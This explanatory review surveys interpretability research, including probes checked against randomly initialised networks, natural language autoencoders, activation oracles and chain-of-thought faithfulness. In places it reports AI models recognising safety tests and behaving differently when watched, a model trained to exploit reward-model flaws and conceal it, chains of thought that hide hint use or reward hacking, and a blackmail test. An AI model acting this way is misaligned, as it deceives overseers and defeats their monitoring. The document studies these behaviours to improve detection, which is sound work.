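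Lindsey and colleagues used this method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they put in a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a different line ending in "green". The model had therefore represented a possible last word in advance, rather than choosing a rhyme only at the end, and that representation affected the line.

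This is strong evidence about those couplets, but it doesn't show how often the model plans. The researchers found their graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also take the attention shares as given, so they don't explain why the network attended to one word and not another.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a later case involving attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice set, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm. The model might have come to treat the wrong answer as true, or it might have had the right answer available and failed to use it.

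The researchers traced the drop in accuracy to the comparison that produces attention scores. Refusal features at the attending position interacted with harm features at the positions it attended to, which lowered attention to the correct answer. Steering against a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%, or about 120 of the 129 questions.

So the wrong answers depended heavily on that feature. The 93% is weaker evidence for the particular route through attention, because a refusal feature could also affect an answer in other ways. Pushing an unrelated feature by the same amount would be a useful comparison, and should leave accuracy near 48.1%. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

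### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found spots in its brain whose activity apparently predicted the emotions in the photographs. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number that would pass by chance.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on BERT, the transformer from the shortcut tests. They gave it entirely random weights, so it had learned nothing, then ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. At every layer, they looked for sentiment in the principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) and with a probe. Several components correlated "significantly" with sentiment, and the probe did better than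 chance.

The correlations and the probe's success need different explanations. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about ten of 200 tested combinations of layer and component should pass by chance. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00025 here. Méloux and colleagues don't expect the weak correlations to meet that threshold.

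The probe's accuracy was measured on sentences left out of the fitting, so it isn't luck. A random network still gives a word the same embedding each time, so the average over a sentence is something like a scrambled word count. A probe can learn sentiment from that average much as the film classifier does. The average does contain the information, but it came from the sentence and the labels rather than from anything BERT had learned.

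A larger experiment compared the ordinary trained BERT with 100 randomly initialised copies, using 1,000 sentences. The probe on the trained network did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish it from probes on the random networks at any layer. Doing better than guessing was therefore no evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment. Training may still have added something, since a sample of this size can miss a modest advantage, and the trained network's advantage tended to grow in later layers.

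For parts of speech, the middle layers of the trained network beat the random copies, though by much less than they beat a baseline that always guessed the most common tag. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the words themselves.

A result can be statistically overwhelming and still be small. For example, Méloux and colleagues trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Probes on the model's embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, so their predictions accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. With random layers on top of the trained embeddings, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but the random networks varied so little that the gap reached about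 25 standard deviations by the final layers. Training those layers improved the model's representation of geography, but most of what the probes could read was already in the embeddings.

Other methods have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. Such features may be easy to find in text, because a feature that responds to one word has an obvious name even if the network has learned nothing about that word. They also cite exhaustive searches of toy networks, some of them random, that found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour.

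### Four ways to be wrong

Méloux and colleagues sort these failures into four groups:

- Estimation error means that the result depends on luck, the sample or the settings, as with the salmon.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. Fixed word weights fail in this way on "not good".
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
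- A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs when, for example, a researcher shows that a probe can read sentiment and reports that the network computes it.

The random BERT involves both estimation error and the mismatch. Testing on new data helps with estimation error, since a chance correlation will usually vanish on new sentences, but it doesn't help with the mismatch. A probe on a random network still works on new sentences because the words it relies on also appear there.

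Méloux and colleagues regard non-identifiability as the deepest problem, and it can arise in two ways. One is underspecification, where there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. Suppose every favourable review in a collection is long. A probe that detects sentiment and a probe that detects length would get identical scores. Adding short favourable reviews would distinguish them. A rule against complicated probes might also distinguish them, if one of the explanations needs a complicated probe.

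A network's behaviour is overdetermined when the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce it. More data of the same sort won't settle which mechanism is "the" explanation. Suppose a network copies an input of 0 or 1 along two paths, P and Q, and outputs 1 if either path carries a 1. A common way to test a circuit is to switch off everything outside it and check whether the output is still right. Both P and Q pass this test, because the output is always right with either path left on alone. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because each consists of one path.

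Switching off one path at a time resolves this case. If the researcher switches off only P, the output stays right, which contradicts the claim that the output depends on P alone. Switching off only Q likewise contradicts the claim that it depends on Q alone. The description "either path is enough" predicts all four results. Large networks also contain this kind of redundancy. Ablating a part sometimes has little effect because other parts compensate, so the lack of an effect is poor evidence that the part was unused.

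Swapping activations between inputs is a more demanding test than switching parts of the network off. If researchers think a network that adds three numbers first stores the sum of the first two, they can run it on 1 + 2 + 4 and replace the supposed subtotal with the one from 5 + 3 + 1. If they are right, the output should be 8 + 4 = 12. Researchers score an explanation by the share of swaps it predicts correctly, but a high score for one explanation doesn't rule out a high score for an incompatible one. If researchers allow a flexible enough mapping between the activations and the supposed subtotal, even a random network can appear to implement the explanation.

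Some researchers reply that a network does run one particular algorithm and that better tools will find it. Méloux and colleagues can accept this, because even if there is one true algorithm, a researcher can claim to have found it only when the evidence rules out the rivals.

### Reporting a result against its control

In a randomised control, researchers run the same analysis on a network in which training cannot have produced the effect. Different controls rule out different explanations, so researchers should report which control they used alongside the result.

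| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | Could the method get this score by fitting noise? |
| Give each word an arbitrary label and train a probe to predict it (a control task) | Is the probe just memorising words? |
| Keep the embeddings and randomise the layers | Was the information already in the embeddings? |
| Randomise all the weights | Does the result require a trained network at all? |

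For a set of B random networks, Méloux and colleagues calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (B + 1)

Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained network with 80% accuracy. Probes on 100 random networks average 76%, and seven reach at least 80%, so p = 8/101, or about 0.08. Reporting "80%, against 50% for guessing" would be true but would suggest that training accounts for the 30-point difference. To report the result fairly, researchers would give the 80%, the 76% and the p-value, and say that the experiment showed no clear effect of training. If none of the random networks had reached 80%, p would be about 0.01, and researchers could claim a gain of 4 points.

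The test doesn't have to take much compute. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained one, and most of these controls don't require retraining the large model. To test a circuit, researchers can score the random networks by how well the circuit reproduces the behaviour instead of by a probe's accuracy. Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to report how much the result varies across samples and settings, and to list every explanation that fits equally well instead of picking one. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

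### Should researchers still aim for a full account?

Google DeepMind's team spent years trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In a December 2025 post, it announced that it had turned to narrower, practical goals because progress had been disappointing. The errors in sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away, networks compensated for ablated parts, and most existing methods worked poorly on models that reason at length and use tools. The team now chooses a measurable task that stands in for a larger safety goal, tries the simplest method first, and judges the work by the result.

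Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing safety tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations for two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than subtraction, which did not require a full account of how the model recognised tests. Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is hard to check whether such an intervention reveals hidden behaviour or causes it. One check would be to subtract random directions of the same size.

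Critics object more to the choice of goals than to the result. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that important discoveries often come from curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what theirs would be good for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that requiring a method to beat simpler rivals on a metric selects for work that improves the metric, whether or not it produces understanding. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change of direction but asks how a researcher would notice that a task had stopped tracking the larger goal.

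The team allows curiosity-driven research for about two weeks at a time, followed by a test, and it accepts a falsifiable prediction about a model's mechanism as a task. That answers part of the first objection. The last is harder to answer, because the team advises researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own tasks, which is sensible but doesn't give them a procedure for doing so. Méloux and colleagues point out that a practical test also needs a control, because a method can look useful on a benchmark that a random network would pass.

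Anthropic's team, long the best-known advocate of the ambitious programme, described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe what a model is doing at different levels of detail. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, so its text reveals less, and monitors that inspect activations matter more. Another is the need to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. One line of work translates activations into prose, which raises problems of its own.

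In October 2026, between the two announcements, Cammarata offered a much more optimistic view. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are mostly readable. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence. He now thinks that the famous image neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

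His language-model evidence comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. A "neuron pole" is one of the two directions in which a neuron can be active. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

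On his account, many neurons that seem to have unrelated functions developed from a single function. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Following the neuron through training shows how these meanings are connected, while someone who saw only the trained neuron might think they had been packed together arbitrarily.

The percentages depend on which activations the audit ignores as too weak and on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against treating the score as precise. The theory is also hard to refute because "related" is a flexible idea, and someone who looks for a link between two meanings will often find one. Running the same audit on a network with random weights would show how many neurons seem readable even without training.

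Other researchers disagree about both the theory and its importance. According to newsroomamerica.com's 2026 report on the debate, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% may not measure the same thing, since someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how millions of them combine to produce a paragraph.

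Superposition may matter most in the connections between neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, the running total that passes between layers, but not in the feed-forward neurons, where it would cause too much interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still treat neurons as polysemantic. They add that even perfectly readable features would have to interact through the crowded residual stream. Two features that are never active together can then appear strongly connected, and someone reading the weights might infer a circuit that the model never uses. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens.

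*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises further evidence for readable neurons that Goodfire has since published. In models that use only some of their parts for each token, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. Automatically written descriptions of neurons also helped to predict when those neurons would be active. The first result suggests that a reader can ignore most of the activity on typical text. But an activation that hardly matters on typical text could matter a great deal in situations nobody had foreseen, and the essay notes that people wanted to look inside these models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in such situations.

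## Translating a network's internal state into sentences

Even if every neuron or feature has a readable label, a person still has to work out what dozens of them mean when they are active together. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method called a natural language autoencoder, which instead describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of English (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

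### From numbers to text and back

Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a code and learns to rebuild the activation from it, but here the code is English. The model under study stays fixed, and two modified copies of it do the translating:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation, h, in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a description of it, z.
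2. The reconstructor receives only the description and computes its own version of the activation, R(z).
3. The training program measures the squared distance between the two activations.

Training makes the average of this distance as small as possible:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write the kinds of description that led to small errors. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

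FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from guessing h̄ every time. If that error is 0.40 and the autoencoder's error is 0.14, the autoencoder leaves 35% of the variance unexplained, and its FVE is 0.65.

When the researchers began with plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never been trained on inputs with an activation in place of a word. They therefore first trained both copies on real activations paired with notes written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read snippets of text and noted what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. It never saw the activations, so its notes were guesses based on the text. This warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. During full training, a penalty kept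 the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had learned from the notes.

### Why a false description can score well

The verbalizer's text affects the error only through the activation that the reconstructor computes from it. If the verbalizer wrote "Tuesday" for every input about dogs and "Wednesday" for every input about tax, a reconstructor that had learned this code would do as well as one that read "dogs" and "tax".

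A false statement can also remain in a description because the reconstructor doesn't use it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description with two parts. The first links the activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, the second could be replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the reconstruction would be just as good. Šekrst and Geld conclude that a good reconstruction shows that the text identifies the activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does.

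Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective does not require the text to be readable, or even related to the activation. They looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the words.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found both kinds of failure. In small synthetic tests, where the content of every activation was known, all five ordinary training runs developed private codes, false wording that the reconstructor relied on. With an autoencoder that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the problem was mostly idle claims. Dingeto replaced specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time, and found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the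 claims. The true figure is probably higher, because this test often misses claims that matter. Still, the reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the score seems to reflect the text's general subject more than its particular facts.

### What the descriptions have helped to find

The method has nevertheless been useful in practice. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian after a prompt that mentioned vodka. The word did not seem to be the cause, because the descriptions referred to Russian before it appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and hardly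 ever mentioned any other foreign language. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose responses were still in the original language.

The training data is much stronger evidence for this diagnosis than the descriptions are, and the descriptions may not have been needed to reach it. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) told two Claude models, both trained before the case became public, about the behaviour but not its cause. They asked each model ten times for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 put the right cause first nine times, and Opus 4.5 put it in its first three guesses six times.

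Researchers can also test a description by editing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In the couplet from Anthropic's earlier study of rhyme planning, the description of Opus 4.6's activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then passed both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two activations to the model's activation at the line break. When they added enough of it, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled.

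That edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, but a further experiment made this explanation less plausible. The system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers then replaced the reward in the description with a penalty. After this edit, the model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change to the activation. The result is fragile, since the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld add that the edited state could be a belief about rewards or just a record of the instructions, and either would respond to the edit in the same way.

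The auditing test was harder because the auditor wasn't told what to look for. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score responses during training, and to hide this. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study, and it had odd habits such as putting chocolate in recipes. An automated auditor succeeded if it found the common cause of the habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditor with access to the descriptions but not the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

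This is a clear improvement, but the auditor still lost at least 85% of its games. The descriptions didn't help when the auditor could search only the pretraining texts, because it usually found the fictional study almost immediately. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions of a later layer mentioned some of the odd habits but not what linked them.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations to form analogies like "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The verbalizer's descriptions of the results mostly named the word that completed the analogy and rarely mentioned the subtracted one. Such an activation doesn't come from any single text, so the verbalizer can't have been summarising one. They also found that an autoencoder usually still works after the model it describes has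 been lightly trained further.

### Invented details

The description of the rhyming couplet quoted a line about wearing a white jacket and painting in the summer, which was nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many such inventions, most of them on the right subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a particular source that the text did not mention. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were true more often than claims that appeared once.

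They therefore read the descriptions by a few rules:

- Look for themes, and don't rely on any single claim.
- Give more weight to a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens.
- Check claims about the input against the input itself.
- Confirm important findings by another method.

These rules are sensible for claims about the input, the kind of claim the researchers tested them on. Nobody knows whether a recurring claim about the model's reasoning is also more likely to be true, because there is no transcript of the reasoning to check it against.

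The rate of false claims in the descriptions stayed roughly flat throughout training. When the researchers deleted individual claims, losing a true one usually damaged the reconstruction more than losing a false one. This should have given true claims an advantage in training, but the effect was noisy.

Lek, Xia and colleagues found a worse trend when they trained autoencoders for three open models (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). As the FVE rose, the descriptions gave another model more information for answering questions about the text, but they also contained more unsupported claims and more bad writing. In descriptions from the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, 76% to 93% of the claims had no support in the input. Yet a reader model using the same descriptions picked the true continuation of a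 text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description can therefore be useful even when most of its claims are unsupported.

Lek and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the reconstructor so that it learns the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of making one best guess. For Gemma-3-12B, this lowered the share of unsupported claims from 78% to 61%, with little change in how useful the descriptions were.

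### Starting from false descriptions

Claude's guesses from the text might also determine what the finished autoencoder writes. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that tested this by corrupting the guesses before the warm start. Its researchers used Anthropic's published code and changed little besides the guesses and the amount of training text.

Training can remove irrelevant material from descriptions. In the mildest version, every note ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", after the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to add it to every description, but reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. Descriptions had a length limit, and the unchanging sentence took up space without giving the reconstructor any information about the particular activation. In a harder version, Claude worked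 a love of Carthage into the notes themselves. Carthage still appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200.

Falsehoods about the text were much harder to remove. In the last version, Claude identified what mattered in each snippet and then wrote something related but false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers trained one autoencoder on these notes and a control on ordinary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in each autoencoder's descriptions of 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit for partly true claims.

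| | Ordinary notes | False notes |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended with almost the same FVE (0.70 and 0.68), although the control's claims were true about ten times as often. Full training made the false-start descriptions slightly more truthful and the ordinary ones much less truthful. The final scores alone give no reason to suspect that one of the autoencoders wrote almost nothing true. This is a failure of identifiability, because the reconstruction score can't distinguish between two incompatible sets of descriptions.

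The most likely reason is that a small amount of true information can raise the score a lot. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last words of the snippet correctly. An autoencoder that started from notes about the last word alone reached an FVE of 0.67, so that word may account for most of the score. The false claims may also have worked as a code, since they were related to the text in ways that a reconstructor could learn. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these two factors contributes.

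It also does not show that every such autoencoder is this unreliable. The researchers studied one small, fairly old model and used 20,000 documents, while Anthropic used 100,000. Their control reached an FVE of 0.70, against Anthropic's 0.75 for the same model. Anthropic's autoencoder for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 made true claims about the input far more often. Of its claims about themes, 64% were true, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. Yet its FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of the autoencoder trained on falsehoods.

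The smaller dataset is probably not the main reason for the low truth rate. Lek and colleagues used a different judge on the Qwen autoencoder that Anthropic released and found support for only about 7% of its claims, close to the control's 7.6%. The figure was about 24% for the two largest open models they examined, which suggests that larger models do better.

All these percentages measure how often claims are true of the text. A claim that is wrong about the text could still describe the activation correctly, for example if the model had misread a name. But nobody has shown that such cases account for more than a few of the errors, and it would be an odd coincidence if they accounted for most of them.

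### Do the descriptions help to predict behaviour?

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on thousands of odd behaviours they found by running open models on mostly real user prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

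The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They scored its answers by the chance that it rated an edit that changed the behaviour above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Opus scored 0.814 with the conversation alone, 0.808 with descriptions of the activations added, and 0.812 with sparse autoencoder features added, so neither helped. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, the descriptions lowered the score from 0.793 to 0.654.

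The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. They stated the cause outright for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. They could also mislead. Gemma once filled in a Twitch channel as "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

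This test favours reading the conversation, because the cause was always in the prompt, where an attentive reader could notice it. In the auditing game, the cause lay in the model's training and left unusual content in its activations. The descriptions are therefore more promising for noticing something unusual than for explaining an ordinary response.

### Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens

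An activation oracle is a language model that answers a question about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?", instead of writing an open description. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on several such tasks and found that the oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing benchmarks. In the later prediction test, an oracle helped no more than the other tools.

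An oracle suits a researcher who already has a question, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording questions changed their oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. When given a query about getting past electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up reason involving memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian.

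Text generated from a network's activations may add nothing that a reader couldn't get from the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, a model did as well when given only the input as when given the activations. An evaluation therefore needs to compare the method with a reader who sees only the input, much as a probe's results need to be compared with those from a network with random weights.

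The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, produces lists of words rather than sentences. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, which here shows how small changes in an activation would affect the model's later outputs. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get one fixed linear map for each layer. Applied to an activation, the map gives the words that the activation tends to make the model more likely to produce, or that the model is "poised to verbalize", as MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) puts it.

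Unlike a verbalizer, a fixed linear map can't make up a story around the words it lists. But it also can't show how the words are related, and the list can contain spurious entries. Some positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. An improved version, which Anthropic described in October 2026 as preliminary work, groups similar activations, computes a separate map for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor results.

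### What confirmation a description needs

Someone looking through many conversations for anything strange can use these descriptions as they are, because a false lead wastes only the time it takes to check. The Russian case is an example of a good check, because whether the faulty training examples existed did not depend on what the descriptions mentioned.

Šekrst and Geld propose using the reconstructor to test a claim about what the model is doing. The researcher changes only the clause that makes the claim, then reconstructs activations from both versions of the description. If the two activations are the same, the score never supported that clause. If they differ, the researcher can add the difference to the running model and check whether its behaviour changes as the edit implies. For the claim about softening bad news, the researcher might change the clause to say that the model is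 about to be blunt, and the model's next sentence should then become blunter. A random change of the same size should have less effect. It also helps if the expected words don't appear in the edit, as with the odd numbers.

These tests are hardest to do where the descriptions would be most useful. Anthropic reports that the descriptions showed signs of Claude suspecting a test on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. The rate tended to fall when researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation recording only that a prompt looks artificial would give the same results. The measure was also triggered by two of 50 ordinary coding sessions. Both were about designing evaluations, so it can evidently respond to the topic as well as to any suspicion. A stronger test would change "this is a safety test"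 to "this is a real request" and see whether the model behaves differently. Even that would show only that the state affects behaviour, not that it is a belief.

A description that mentions nothing suspicious is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. In a simulation that tested whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the descriptions showed awareness of the test less often than Claude's written reasoning did. The descriptions covered only 50 tokens from each long response, because the verbalizer writes up to about 500 tokens for every activation and describing every activation would have taken too much computation.

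## What a model's own account of its answer is worth

A user can get a language model's written account of why it gave an answer, called a self-explanation, just by asking. This is much easier than translating activations into sentences, which requires access to the model's internal numbers and a specially trained copy of the model. The reasoning a model writes before its final answer is called a chain of thought. The model produces both one token at a time, like any other text, and either can be unfaithful.

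The order of the explanation and the answer matters. Suppose a model reads a patient's details, answers "heart disease" and then writes "because of her age and her chest pain". Those words can't have influenced the diagnosis, because the model wrote them after it. If the model writes about the age and the pain before it answers, the program feeds those words back into the network, and the diagnosis may depend on them.

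A model has to write out intermediate steps to solve some problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability (2025)* points out that information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers, so a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes something down. A network with 96 layers can therefore carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to use the text as working memory, as it does in a long calculation. Naming the capital of France takes few enough steps that the network may have reached the answer before it writes any reasoning, and the reasoning may then play no part in producing the answer.

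Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by altering the chain. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains short or added mistakes, then checked whether the answers changed. The effect varied considerably from task to task. Even when the answer depends on the chain, the chain's plain meaning may not show how the model used it, because models can hide information in the wording of ordinary-looking text.

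### Is it an explanation at all?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a model's self-explanations are not explanations. When a user asks about an earlier output, the model runs again and predicts words that suit the request. Sarkar counts a text as an explanation only if it draws on the training data, parameters or activations that produced the output. If the model has no access to that information while it writes, the text cannot reflect it, even when one prompt asks for both the answer and the explanation. He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

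His example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. It replied that they were and that legal databases contained them, but this answer had no more authority than its first.

When a transformer explains its answer, its attention layers draw on activations at earlier positions, including those where it computed the answer. Some information about that computation is therefore available, but only experiments can show whether the model uses it. The same weights also produce both the answer and the explanation. A network that relies heavily on age in a diagnosis may rely heavily on it again when asked what mattered, and its explanation would then be right even without any record of the first computation.

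Sarkar's sense of "explanation" is also demanding. The statement "I said heart disease because of her age" mentions no parameter or activation, but it is still a claim about the model that anyone can test by changing the age.

### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can test whether a model's account leaves out a real cause by supplying the cause themselves. According to Young, Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern, or an answer attributed to an authority. These features shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention the features.

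In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the design to models trained to write long chains of thought. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had influenced the answer. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Chains that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, their chains mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

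Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each hint, which always pointed to a wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the answer as influenced, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | What the prompt contained | Acknowledged |
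|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A claim that a Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Formatted data listing this option as the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | A claim that the automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | A claim that the option comes from an answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% |

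The sixth hint only moved the chosen option to the top of the list, and it changed too few answers to compare. Overall, the chains acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 influenced answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size.

The two studies differ too much for the rise from 25% to about 70% to show that newer models are more open. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both, and its rate rose from 39% in the first to 74.8% in the second. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the gap.

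The measured rate of acknowledgment depends just as much on the judge. On the professor hint, a second procedure that combined keywords with a panel of three models gave a rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% when Claude was the judge. The keyword stage accepted any mention of what the professor believed, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A chain of thought might include the professor's view and a statement that the problem will be solved independently, followed by an argument for the professor's option. Whether that counts as acknowledging the influence depends partly on the definition.

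The measure of influence is also somewhat noisy, because each model answered each version of a question only once, and answers to hard questions can vary between runs. If a model switched to the hinted option by chance, the switch would be counted as an influence that the chain left out, so the true rates at which chains mention the hint may be somewhat higher.

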